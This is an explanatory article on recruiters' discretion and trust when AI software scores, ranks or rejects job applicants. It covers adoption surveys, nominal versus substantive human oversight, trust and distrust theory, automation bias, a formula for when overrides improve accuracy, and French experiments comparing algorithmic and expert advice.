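# Recruiters' discretion and trust when AI recommends whom to hire

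## How AI recommendations reach recruiters and what discretion they leave

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for job candidates, compare applications with job requirements, and score, rank or summarise applicants. Many regard the software as an aid and leave the decision to a person. That person is often a recruiter, whose job is to find, screen and put forward candidates, inside a company or at an agency, though the hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, often makes the final choice.

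A score, a ranking, a shortlist and a suggested rejection from the software are all recommendations, because each favours some candidates over others. The stakes are high for candidates. Hughes, Konnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Problematizing the role of artificial intelligence in hiring and organizational inequalities*, describe hiring as a gatekeeping process that comes before everything else an organisation does with its staff, so a person who is never hired cannot earn a good appraisal or a promotion there.

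### The five stages of recruitment

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides recruitment into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. It also lists what current hiring products do at each stage.

**Job design.** The hiring manager typically defines the responsibilities of the job, and the recruiter works from that definition. Software can draft the job description, and some recruiters also let it draft the interview questions and scoring sheet. The description's wording matters later because screening software often compares each application with it.

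To source candidates, recruiters either advertise the post and wait for applications, or search databases of profiles and approach people who have not applied. When they search, the software returns a filtered list. Database filtering was the most common AI function in the catalogue, and it existed before ChatGPT. The recruiter decides whom to contact, but normally chooses from the list. People the search missed get no message and have no reason to know that it took place.

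During screening, the recruiter compares applications with the job's requirements and decides who goes forward. Most of this work happens in an applicant tracking system, the database where an employer stores applications and follows their progress. The software's outputs constrain the recruiter to different degrees. It may give each application a match score, such as a percentage showing how closely the résumé fits the job description, which is one more piece of information for the recruiter. It may sort all applications by that score, which sets the order of reading. It may also reject some automatically, before anyone has read them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found that employers use automation most often for this early filtering, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*.

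**Interviewing.** Recruiters usually conduct the first interview, and the hiring manager and other staff conduct later ones. Software can suggest questions, transcribe the conversation, and summarise and score the answers. Some products conduct the interview themselves. A hiring manager who did not attend may know the candidate mainly from an automatic summary.

In the offering stage, the hiring manager picks a candidate and the employer makes an offer. Surati and colleagues found no AI functions for this stage in the products they examined. Human authority is therefore clearest at the end of the process, when only a few candidates remain.

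AI agents can work across these stages. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), a recruitment trade press article, uses "agent" to mean software that pursues a goal by taking several steps on its own, within its access rights. An ordinary tool might draft an interview invitation for the recruiter to approve, while an agent might choose the recipients, send the invitations and book the interviews. Surati and colleagues class Eightfold and Covey as agentic software, and they found agent functions in several better-known tools, including LinkedIn Recruiter. With an agent, the recruiter may first learn of a recommendation after the software has acted on it.

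### How many employers use AI in recruitment

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on whom a survey asks and what it counts as use. For the United States, the best recent figure from outside the software industry comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, a professional association for human resources (HR) staff. Of the HR professionals on its research panel whom SHRM surveyed in December 2025, 39% worked in organisations that use AI somewhere in HR, and 27% in organisations that use it for recruiting. (SHRM gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in its main text and 1,722 in its methodology note.) AI was used in HR at 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

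SHRM did not weight the answers to represent American employers, so the 27% figure applies more to its panel than to the country as a whole. The share of applicants who encounter such software is probably higher than the share of employers who use it, because large employers receive more applications.

Companies that sell job-search products report much higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US HR employees involved in hiring. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that 65% of respondents to the same survey said AI rejects applicants before any human review. The 73% figure is 46 percentage points above SHRM's, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The two organisations asked different people different questions,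 and MyPerfectResume has a commercial interest in applicants worrying about software.

European figures show more clearly what employers do with the tools. Randstad (2025), a staffing company, runs a regular survey with the German economic research institute ifo, which 538 HR managers answered in the third quarter of 2025. Among firms that already use AI in recruiting, 70% use it to write job advertisements, 33% to analyse résumés or questionnaires and 31% to preselect candidates. Only 6% use chatbots to conduct interviews.

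Swiss labour-market authorities found much lower use overall. For *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), AMOSA surveyed 663 employers with at least ten staff in November and December 2025, and it does not present them as a representative sample. Only 13% used AI in recruiting. Across the whole sample, 10.9% used it for job advertisements, 3.6% for screening and 1.5% for help with the decision. The German percentages refer only to firms that have adopted AI, so the two sets look further apart than they are. Roughly 28% of the Swiss adopters (3.6 divided by 13) use AI for screening, close to the German 31%. In both countries, most employers that use AI in recruiting do not use it to screen candidates.

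CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), from the UK's professional body for HR, describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited". Australia's equivalent body, AHRI (2025), found that 49% of employers there use no AI in recruitment or selection. For the rest, screening and shortlisting were among the most popular uses.

None of these figures shows how much discretion employers leave to recruiters. A survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius, reported in Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems to screen out* (2026), gives a rough idea. Almost half (49%) let the tracking system organise, rank and flag applications but personally review most résumés. Over a third said the system screens some applications out completely. Two employers counted as using the same kind of software can therefore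 use it quite differently.

### What discretion means

Discretion is a recruiter's practical freedom to depart from the software's recommendations, including the freedom to choose which candidates to look at and by what criteria. It is close to what Surati and colleagues call behavioural agency, the capacity of a person or group to shape decision-making. Permission alone gives a recruiter little discretion, because they may have access to every application but no time to read them.

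Recruiters can exercise discretion in at least four ways.

- **Overriding a recommendation.** The recruiter rejects a candidate whom the software placed high, or advances one whom it placed low. Overrides are the easiest form to count, because a system can log both the recommendation and the decision.
- **Setting the criteria.** The recruiter decides what the software should look for, such as a qualification, a number of years' experience or a location. This happens before any recommendation exists, and it affects every applicant. The recruiter's control may be partial, however. The hiring manager may have fixed the requirements, and the vendor may not let customers change how its model weighs them.
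- **Looking outside the shortlist.** The recruiter opens applications that the software ranked low or searches for people it did not return. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed still runs manual Boolean searches, which combine keywords with "and", "or" and "not", because she finds the best candidates that way.
- **Ignoring the tool.** The recruiter reads the applications without consulting the score. Distrust of the software is one possible reason. The option depends on the employer, though, and some recruiters in the same study said that their companies expect them to use AI.

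A recruiter can have one of these freedoms without the others. For example, a recruiter might be allowed to override any score but have no say over the criteria, or might have written the criteria but never see the candidates who failed them.

### An example with 1,000 applications

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for one vacancy. The software ranks them all, and the recruiter opens the top 50 and can reject any of them for any reason. The system also allows the recruiter to open the other 950, but he or she has other vacancies to fill and doesn't. At two minutes per application, reading the top 50 takes an hour and forty minutes, while reading all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours.

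The employer can truthfully say that a human made the final decision about whom to interview and hire, but the ranking had already determined the outcome for the other 950 applicants. It makes very little difference to them whether they receive an automatic rejection or stay unread in the database, though it affects the employer's paperwork.

In an invented example, 40 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the software ranks 30 of them in the top 50 and the other ten lower down. A recruiter with perfect judgement will reject the 20 unsuitable people in the top 50. The log will show 20 overrides in 50 recommendations, a rate of 40%, which looks like close supervision. But the review corrects only the software's mistakes of inclusion. It does nothing for the ten suitable applicants ranked lower, and their exclusion leaves no trace that would prompt anyone to look for them.

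The other forms of discretion affect more applications. Changing the criteria re-sorts all 1,000. If the recruiter drops a requirement for a particular degree, someone at position 400 may move into the top 50. This helps only if the recruiter has some reason to suspect that the requirement is harmful.

Reading a sample of the unselected applications could supply that reason, and Onrec recommends that employers do so when they try out a tool. In the example, a recruiter who reads 50 of the 950 at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten suitable people, so sampling is a poor way to find the people missed in a single vacancy. Over ten similar vacancies, however, the samples would include about five such people, perhaps enough for the recruiter to notice that they all had a gap in employment or an unusual job title. Reading the samples would double the recruiter's reading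 time.

Growing numbers of applications push recruiters towards the arrangement in this example. LinkedIn has found that US applicants per open role doubled after spring 2022, HR Dive reported in January 2026. In the UK, 58% of employers told the CIPD that they had seen more unsuitable candidates, while only 33% had seen more suitable ones. Employers in that position have good reason to want a filter, and recruiters without one would also leave many applications unread. A ranking should therefore be compared with what a hurried recruiter would have done alone, which might be to read the first 50 applications to arrive. The ranking may well be better than that, but it still determines which applications a person reads.

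### Substantive and nominal oversight

Human oversight of hiring software is substantive when the reviewer has the information, time, authority and motive to change the outcome, and nominal when review is officially part of the process but rarely could or would change the outcome.

In an imagined case of the first kind, a recruiter is filling a bookkeeping post and the software gives one applicant a low score. The recruiter also has the full application, sees that the applicant kept accounts for a family business under a different job title, and has time to phone and check. The recruiter may advance a low-scoring candidate without permission, and the employer judges its recruiters by how well new staff perform, so the applicant gets an interview.

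Removing any one of these conditions can make the review nominal. A recruiter who cannot see the application has only a number to agree or disagree with, and one who lacks time will not make the telephone call. If recruiters must justify advancing a low scorer to a superior in writing, or if the employer rewards only how fast they fill posts, they may notice the mistake and let it stand. But a low number of overrides does not prove that oversight is nominal, because a careful reviewer would mostly agree with an accurate system.

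UK regulators apply a similar test. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, a person must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect, and must have the authority and competence to change it. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers with automated recruitment are probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Many of these employers believed that AI was only supporting human decisions, and the problem was worst in shortlisting, according to a summary by another law firm, Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no*. The ICO's evidence came from just over 30 employers who had volunteered to talk, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). It shows that human oversight was only nominal at some of these employers, but not how common the problem is across the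 country.

Surati and colleagues interviewed a senior recruitment specialist with ten years' experience whose oversight of an AI screening agent was nominal. The agent approves about 15% of applicants, and she said she can "almost blindly" move them on to an interview because they have passed the bot. She still felt in control because she remained responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. She is partly right, since she can set the criteria, but she described no comparable check on individual applicants, including the 85% the agent did not approve.

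## The difference between trust, distrust and reliance

The specialist Surati and colleagues interviewed relies heavily on her screening agent. Another recruiter might rely on the software just as heavily without trusting it, because he has no time to check it or his employer discourages overrides. A third might read every application and happen to agree with the software each time, and the employer's log would look the same for all three.

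Researchers therefore separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the software because one expects it to perform well. Reliance is what the recruiter does with a recommendation. The distinction matters in practice because recruiters who rely on the software because they lack time need more time, and training on the software's weaknesses would change very little.

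### Trust as accepted vulnerability

The most widely used definition of trust in organisations comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A recruiter who sends a hiring manager the software's top ten without reading the applications is vulnerable in this sense, because the manager will blame the recruiter if the ten are poor. The recruiter would risk much less, and need much less trust, by reading all the applications first.

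In this model, people trust a party more when they believe it has ability, benevolence (it wishes them well) and integrity (it keeps to principles they accept). Ability is specific to a domain, so colleagues may trust a gifted technician with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. People also differ in their general readiness to trust.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust if there is no alternative, or if a manager would punish the colleague for letting her down. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust him with such news. Similarly, a recruiter may know that a ranking always favours graduates of certain universities and adjust for this without trusting the ranking.

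The definition does not fit software perfectly. It covers only parties that seem to act of their own will, and a ranking algorithm has no goodwill towards the recruiter. Benevolence and integrity make more sense as qualities of the vendor.

A second difficulty comes from interviews with recruiters. For *Trusting AI*, Ala-Luopa, Koivunen and colleagues interviewed 15 Finnish recruitment experts between December 2020 and February 2021, and concluded that these experts can trust AI only if they are able to evaluate and supervise its results. This seems to contradict a definition in which trust does not depend on monitoring, but recruiters can be able to check the results without checking every one. A recruiter who inspects a few recommendations a week gains some grounds for accepting the others unread, and is still vulnerable if those are wrong.

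### Whether distrust is more than low trust

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, rather than opposite ends of one scale as in the older view, and that a person can have both at once. They defined trust as confident positive expectations of another's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones. People with low trust are therefore hesitant because they lack confidence, whereas people with high distrust are sceptical and watchful because they confidently expect harm.

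Two dimensions give four combinations. The theory concerns relationships between people, but it carries over to a recruiter and a screening tool.

| Trust | Distrust | What the recruiter expects | What the recruiter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing definite, often because the tool is new | Glances at the scores, gives them little weight and does not investigate them |
| High | Low | Good recommendations, with no reason for suspicion | Works down the ranking and rarely opens a low-ranked application |
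| Low | High | Frequent errors and little benefit | Avoids the tool or, if the employer insists on it, checks every score |
| High | High | Good results on some tasks and bad results on others | Accepts recommendations on the first kind of task and checks them on the second |

For example, a recruiter who fills payroll jobs might show the last combination. She has found that the tool reliably identifies applicants who know a particular payroll program, so she no longer checks its skill matches. She has also seen it give low scores to several good applicants who had spent years caring for children, so she now opens every low-scoring application that shows a career break, but no other low-scoring ones. Neither yes nor no on a survey question about whether she trusts the tool would describe her behaviour.

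Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, give a similar example from a field study of Italian journalists. The journalists cultivated politicians as sources and depended on their information, but were wary enough to verify it before publishing it. The 1998 article suggested that this mixture might be the most common state in complex working relationships.

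Schoorman, Mayer and Davis rejected the two-dimensional theory in 2007. They wrote that they could find "no credible evidence" for a separate concept of distrust, and that distrust is the same thing as a complete lack of trust. They argued that trust is specific to a domain, so one can trust a colleague's research and still not want her to present it to senior executives. On their account, the payroll recruiter needs no second dimension to describe her view of the tool, because she has high trust in its skill matching and low trust in its treatment of career breaks.

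This is a good reply, so the payroll example cannot decide between the theories, because both predict that she will check the career breaks and leave the skill matches alone. Better evidence would have to concern a single task. Suppose researchers ask many recruiters only about how a tool scores career breaks. Some have no expectations because they have never used it. Others have strong reasons for both confidence and suspicion, perhaps because it handled breaks very well for one employer and very badly for another. A single scale would put both groups near the middle and predict similar behaviour, whereas the two-dimensional theory predicts that the second group will check the scores far more.

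Questionnaires alone would be weaker evidence that distrust is a separate concept from low trust. People tend to answer positively and negatively worded questions differently, so trust items and distrust items might form two clusters merely because of their wording. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) list many outcomes that researchers have linked to distrust, from revenge to purchasing decisions, but these links would support a separate concept only if distrust predicted the outcomes better than low trust does.

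In *Trust and distrust*, Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill tested whether trust and distrust are separate and whether they can exist together. They studied 56 employees of two British local councils that were reorganising. One council had handled the change well, while the other had made compulsory redundancies and communicated poorly. Participants sorted cards naming feelings, including "trusting" and "distrustful", by how strongly they felt them, and then explained their choices in an interview. The researchers did not mention trust beforehand. The card sort gave little support to the idea that trust and distrust exist together, but it suggested that they could be separate. In the interviews, people associated them with different expectations and behaviour.

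The strongest claim in the 1998 theory, that high trust and high distrust often occur together, was poorly supported, but there was better support for the more modest claim that distrust differs in kind from low trust. However, the participants were judging their employer during a reorganisation, whereas a recruiter can judge software function by function. If the modest claim is right, employers should treat low trust and distrust differently. A record of good recommendations might win over a recruiter who has no opinion of a tool. It would probably not satisfy the payroll recruiter, who already accepts that the tool is mostly good and wants to know how it treats career breaks.

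### Calibrated trust in automation

More trust in hiring software is desirable only if the software deserves it. Lee and See make this the central point of *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on research into aircraft, ships and factories. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. This definition suits software better than the 1995 definition because it does not require the agent to have a will of its own.

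Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain. Information and experience shape beliefs about the automation, which produce an attitude, then an intention to use it or not, and finally behaviour. An operator who trusts a device and intends to use it may still not do so, because they lack the time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance.

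Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation where they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

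Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of the automation's capability, while Lewicki and colleagues use it for a firm negative expectation. A recruiter who thinks an excellent tool is merely good distrusts it only in Lee and See's sense. If she firmly expects a bad tool to make mistakes, she distrusts it in Lewicki and colleagues' sense, but her trust is well calibrated. "Undertrust" is a clearer name for what Lee and See describe.

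Calibration also has to be specific. Imagine that software makes 1,000 screening decisions. It is right on 90% of the 800 ordinary applications and 65% of the 200 that show a career break, so it is right on 720 plus 130, or 85% overall. A recruiter who believes the tool is right 85% of the time has the correct average, but she will trust it too much on applications with a career break and slightly too little on the rest. Lee and See say that trust has functional specificity when it follows these differences between tasks. Trust can also be specific to a time, as when a recruiter becomes more careful after the vendor changes the model.

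They name three kinds of information on which people can base their trust:

- **Performance** is what the automation does and has done, such as how earlier recommendations turned out.
- **Process** is how it works, for instance whether it compares whole career histories or only counts matching words.
- **Purpose** is what its designers made it for. A vendor may have built a tool to cut the hours spent on each vacancy, which is not the same aim as finding unusual candidates.

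Recruiters are poorly placed to judge how well an AI tool performs, because they learn how well candidates do in the job only if the employer hires them. A pilot, by contrast, usually finds out whether the autopilot held its course. Recruiters don't see which candidates were wrongly rejected, so their experience can make the tool look better than it is. Trust that rests on a single basis, such as this experience, also tends to be fragile.

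Naturally suspicious people do not necessarily make the best reviewers. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this needs more research.

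### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion, a well-known failure of calibration, is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in 2015, after experiments in which people made forecasts, in some cases about how well business students would do, based on their application data. Participants who had seen a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to use it afterwards, even when they had seen it forecast better than a human.

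Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. The idea came from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, in which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described people using automated aids instead of looking for information themselves. The bias can make a recruiter accept a bad recommendation or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is most likely with a system that works well, because people can then reasonably turn their attention to something else.

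A recruiter can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, even though they sound like opposites, because the terms rest on different comparisons. To detect algorithm aversion, a researcher compares how people treat the same advice from an algorithm and from a person. To detect automation bias, the researcher compares people's decisions with the evidence they had or could have looked up. For example, a recruiter might give a score of 40 from the software less weight than he would give the same score from a colleague, and still let it lower his opinion of an applicant whose file he has not opened.

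One person can also move between trust, distrust and reliance depending on the task and recent events. Suppose the software recommends a lorry driver for a nursing post. The recruiter ignores its suggestions for nursing posts for the next month, but he goes on accepting its rejections of warehouse applicants because those have never given him any trouble. He has no way of knowing whether those rejections were right. Conspicuous errors encourage aversion to the tool, but wrongful rejections usually go unseen in recruitment, so they do nothing to reduce automation bias.

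Behaviour alone is not enough to show that a recruiter has algorithm aversion or automation bias. A recruiter who overrides a tool because it has a poor record is not averse to algorithms, and would presumably ignore a colleague with the same record. Frequent agreement with a tool is not automation bias if the recruiter looked at the evidence and the tool was right.

### When overriding helps

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how many of them are correct. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, such as whether to advance an applicant, and each has a right answer. Let *a* be the share of decisions in which the software is right, *o* the share that the recruiter overrides, and *r* the share of those overrides that are correct.

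With only two possible answers, a correct override always replaces a wrong recommendation and a mistaken override always replaces a right one. Correct overrides therefore add *o* × *r* to the software's accuracy, and mistaken ones subtract *o* × (1 − *r*):

final accuracy = *a* + *or* − *o*(1 − *r*) = *a* + *o*(2*r* − 1)

The last term is positive only when *r* is greater than one half, so overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. Otherwise, they have no effect or do harm.

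If software is right in 850 of 1,000 decisions (*a* = 0.85) and a recruiter overrides 100 of the 1,000 (*o* = 0.10), the effect on accuracy depends on how many overrides are correct. If 30 are correct (*r* = 0.3), she fixes 30 mistakes and makes 70 new ones, so accuracy falls to 0.81. If 70 are correct (*r* = 0.7), accuracy rises to 0.89. An auditor who counted only the overrides would find the same 10% rate in both cases.

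The software's accuracy does not appear in the rule about one half, but it limits how high *r* can be, since the recruiter cannot correct more mistakes than the software makes. If the software is right in 970 of 1,000 cases and the recruiter overrides 100 of them, at most 30 overrides can be correct, so even a recruiter who finds every mistake will reduce accuracy from 0.97 to 0.93. In general, overriding can help only if *o* is less than 2(1 − *a*). That limit is 30% of decisions for software that is right 85% of the time, and 6% for software that is right 97% of the time. An employer that sets a minimum number of overrides as proof of human involvement could make its decisions worse.

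The formula also shows why well-founded distrust is not enough. In the earlier example, the software was wrong on 70 of the 200 applications with a career break. A recruiter who knew this and reversed all 200 decisions would correct those 70 errors but introduce 130 new ones, and overall accuracy would fall from 0.85 to 0.79. If she instead read the 200 files, made phone calls when something was unclear, and overrode 60 decisions, 48 of them correctly, accuracy would rise to 0.886. Because of her distrust, she knows which group of applications to check, but she needs information about the individual applicants to find the mistakes.

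Two assumptions limit this calculation. The first is that all errors are equally serious. Suppose all 100 overrides advance applicants whom the software had rejected, and finding a suitable person is worth four times the cost of a wasted interview. If 30 of them are correct, their benefit equals the cost of 120 wasted interviews, while the other 70 waste only 70 interviews, so the overrides are worthwhile even though accuracy has fallen. At that ratio, the overrides break even when one in five is correct. The second assumption is that somebody can tell which decisions were right. To estimate *r*, employers have to find out how good the applicants were, including some they would normally have turned away.

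### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. Their conditions overlap with the information, time, authority and motive that make oversight substantive, but add self-control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much each setting requires.

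**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For software that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it may be enough that a person can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. An option that only seems to have an effect, such as a broken stop button, gives no causal power. The recruiter's trust or distrust doesn't change their causal power, because an override function works the same whatever its user feels. But the employer's trust can affect it, because a company that is very confident in its software may let it send rejections automatically, leaving the recruiter nothing to override.

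Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Excessive trust directly weakens this access, because a recruiter who expects the score to be right stops looking for evidence that it is wrong. Even a recruiter who does look may notice mainly what agrees with a score she has already seen. One remedy is to form her own opinion before seeing the score. Sterz and colleagues also report that making people take time to think about a case before deciding seems to reduce the effect somewhat, although people then like the system less.

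Distrust can improve or damage epistemic access. Alcover (2019) notes that a healthy amount of distrust makes people more watchful for problems. The payroll recruiter's distrust is of this kind because it leads her to check the right files. A recruiter who distrusts the tool so broadly that he never opens it doesn't learn when it fails, and he misses any useful information it has.

**Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Tiredness and boredom can undermine it, as can long experience of a system that never seems to fail, which may produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Distrust might protect against this, but a recruiter who double-checks everything will also get tired.

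An overseer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to prevent unfair treatment and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. Trust can weaken a recruiter's intention to review recommendations if she comes to see reviewing as pointless. Distrust can turn that intention into one to defeat the software. People in badly designed jobs also sometimes override a system just to feel needed. Accountability may make a recruiter more careful if she must explain all her decisions, but if she must explain only her overrides, she may avoid making them.

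According to the paper's overview, automation bias harms epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions but leaves causal power intact. An employer can therefore give its recruiters full authority over every decision and still get poor oversight. In the override formula, causal power makes a high *o* possible, and *r* depends largely on epistemic access.

Sterz and colleagues also treat effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this view, a recruiter who could not have known about a wrongful rejection, or could not have changed it, is not responsible for it, even if company policy names her as the decision-maker. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers feel much the same way. Participants who had no meaningful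 choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured feelings about a drone, not the quality of hiring decisions, but it gives some reason to think that recruiters with no real options will also stop feeling responsible.

Employers can support some of the conditions through job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy to help overseers stay attentive, and satisfying work to encourage good intentions. It concedes that design may not stop people who have conflicting interests.

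At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters decide for each vacancy whether to consult a list of AI recommendations, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seems. They can ignore the list, add candidates from their own searches, and choose whom to contact. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, consider this workflow in line with the preconditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. It clearly gives recruiters causal power and lets them open the CVs, but it cannot guarantee the other conditions. Recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy on average, click on 24 and contact 23 candidates, but these counts do not measure how carefully they read the CVs.

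## Whether recruiters prefer human or machine advice

Experiments can separate recruiters' trust in advice from their reliance on it, which an employer's log cannot do. Researchers give recruiters advice about the same candidates, telling some recruiters that it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. They then compare how much the recruiters say they trust the advice with how much they follow it. In most of these experiments, recruiters said they trusted advice more when told it came from a person, but their decisions often did not match that preference.

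### A choice between two résumés

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested 694 French professionals who take part in recruitment, about half of whom had done so for at least three years. Each read a job description for an HR manager and two short, fictitious résumés. One résumé matched the description exactly, while the other fell short on experience, education, languages and managerial skills.

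The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from a human or an algorithm and whether it favoured the better or the weaker résumé, which gave four groups. A fifth group received no advice. The human adviser was the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used several times, and participants received the advice as extracts from telephone conversations. The algorithm, "HR Predict", came from a fictional start-up and ranked applicants by how well they matched the job description.

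Participants rated their trust in the advice on a nine-point scale, scored each résumé on a ten-point scale and chose which was better. The table shows each group's average trust and the average lead of the better résumé (its score minus the weaker one's). A negative lead means the group gave the weaker résumé a higher average score.

| Advice | Trust in the advice | Lead of the better résumé |
|---|---|---|
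| None | – | 0.54 |
| Algorithm, correct | 6.63 | 0.63 |
| Algorithm, wrong | 6.50 | −0.20 |
| Expert, correct | 7.11 | 0.77 |
| Expert, wrong | 6.90 | 0.32 |

Recruiters trusted the expert's advice more than the algorithm's, by 0.44 points on average. They trusted wrong advice almost as much as correct advice from the same source, and the small differences could be due to chance. Even the algorithm's wrong advice scored 6.5 out of 9 for trust, so these recruiters did not, on average, distrust the algorithm.

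Correct advice from either the expert or the algorithm made little difference to the scores. When the algorithm gave wrong advice, 55.4% of recruiters ranked the weaker résumé first, compared with 40% when the expert gave the same advice and 35.8% with no advice. The algorithm's mistake therefore changed the choice of roughly one recruiter in five. The others who chose the weaker résumé would probably have done so anyway, because the task was harder than the researchers' description of the résumés suggests.

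Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux consider automation bias a possible explanation, but they also suggest that recruiters may have assumed the software had detected something they had missed. That would be a reasonable assumption if they were unsure between two candidates.

The experiment is less clear on whether an algorithm's errors do more harm than a person's. Replacing correct advice with wrong advice reduced the better résumé's lead by 0.83 points when the advice came from the algorithm and by 0.44 points when it came from the expert. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

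### Whether recruiters with less trust still followed the algorithm

As a group, the recruiters advised by the algorithm reported less trust and followed wrong advice more often. But the individual recruiters who trusted the algorithm least may have been the ones who ignored its advice.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux therefore looked for characteristics that predicted which recruiters would choose the weaker résumé after the algorithm recommended it. Each additional point of trust in the algorithm was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of choosing that résumé, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. Some recruiters with low trust may well have followed the wrong advice, but the analysis cannot show how many.

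The analysis also seems to have counted people who received correct advice as people who did not follow wrong advice, which would blur any real relationship. The sample is described in the text as 156 people, all of whom had received wrong algorithmic advice, but the results table lists 287, the number who had received any algorithmic advice. The reported log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, is possible only with the larger number.

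Subject to that caution, recruiters who thought their own assessment was better than the algorithm's were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and conscientious recruiters were less likely to. More experienced recruiters also seemed more likely to follow wrong advice, though this result was borderline.

Recruiters who felt more competent at recruiting trusted the algorithm more, although the researchers had expected them to trust it less. They also trusted the human expert more. A general readiness to trust automation was by far the best predictor of trust in the algorithm. Recruiters who had used such software at work trusted the algorithm slightly less than those who had not.

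None of the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure predicted trust in the algorithm once the researchers controlled for the other characteristics. Among recruiters who received its wrong advice, extraverts trusted it somewhat more and anxious people somewhat less, but each trait explained only about 4% of the variation in trust. The researchers measured personality with ten questions, and the answers were not very consistent with one another. These results are too weak to justify choosing reviewers by personality.

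### When the expert and the algorithm disagree

The same researchers then gave 746 professionals advice from both sources at once. This design is better for comparing trust because each person rates both. In *Comment l’intelligence artificielle transforme les pratiques de recrutement ?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux report the following results.

| Advice | Chose the better résumé | Trust in the algorithm | Trust in the expert |
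|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | – | – |
| Both correct | 79.9% | 6.85 | 7.21 |
| Both wrong | 48.3% | 6.50 | 6.93 |
| Algorithm correct, expert wrong | 59.7% | 6.58 | 7.30 |
| Algorithm wrong, expert correct | 50.0% | 6.44 | 7.14 |

Every group trusted the expert more than the algorithm. Trust in the expert was highest, at 7.30, in the group where the expert was wrong and the algorithm was right.

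Their choices showed no such preference for the expert. When the advisers disagreed, 59.7% of recruiters sided with the algorithm if it was right and 50% if it was wrong, an average of about 55%. If the five groups were similar in size, at about 150 people each, a majority this small could be due to chance.

Recruiters who received advice from a mistaken algorithm and a correct expert split exactly evenly between the two, so the researchers' conclusion that recruiters follow the mistaken algorithm more is too strong. A weaker version is defensible, because this combination significantly reduced the share of recruiters who chose the better résumé compared with no advice, while a mistaken expert opposed by a correct algorithm did not.

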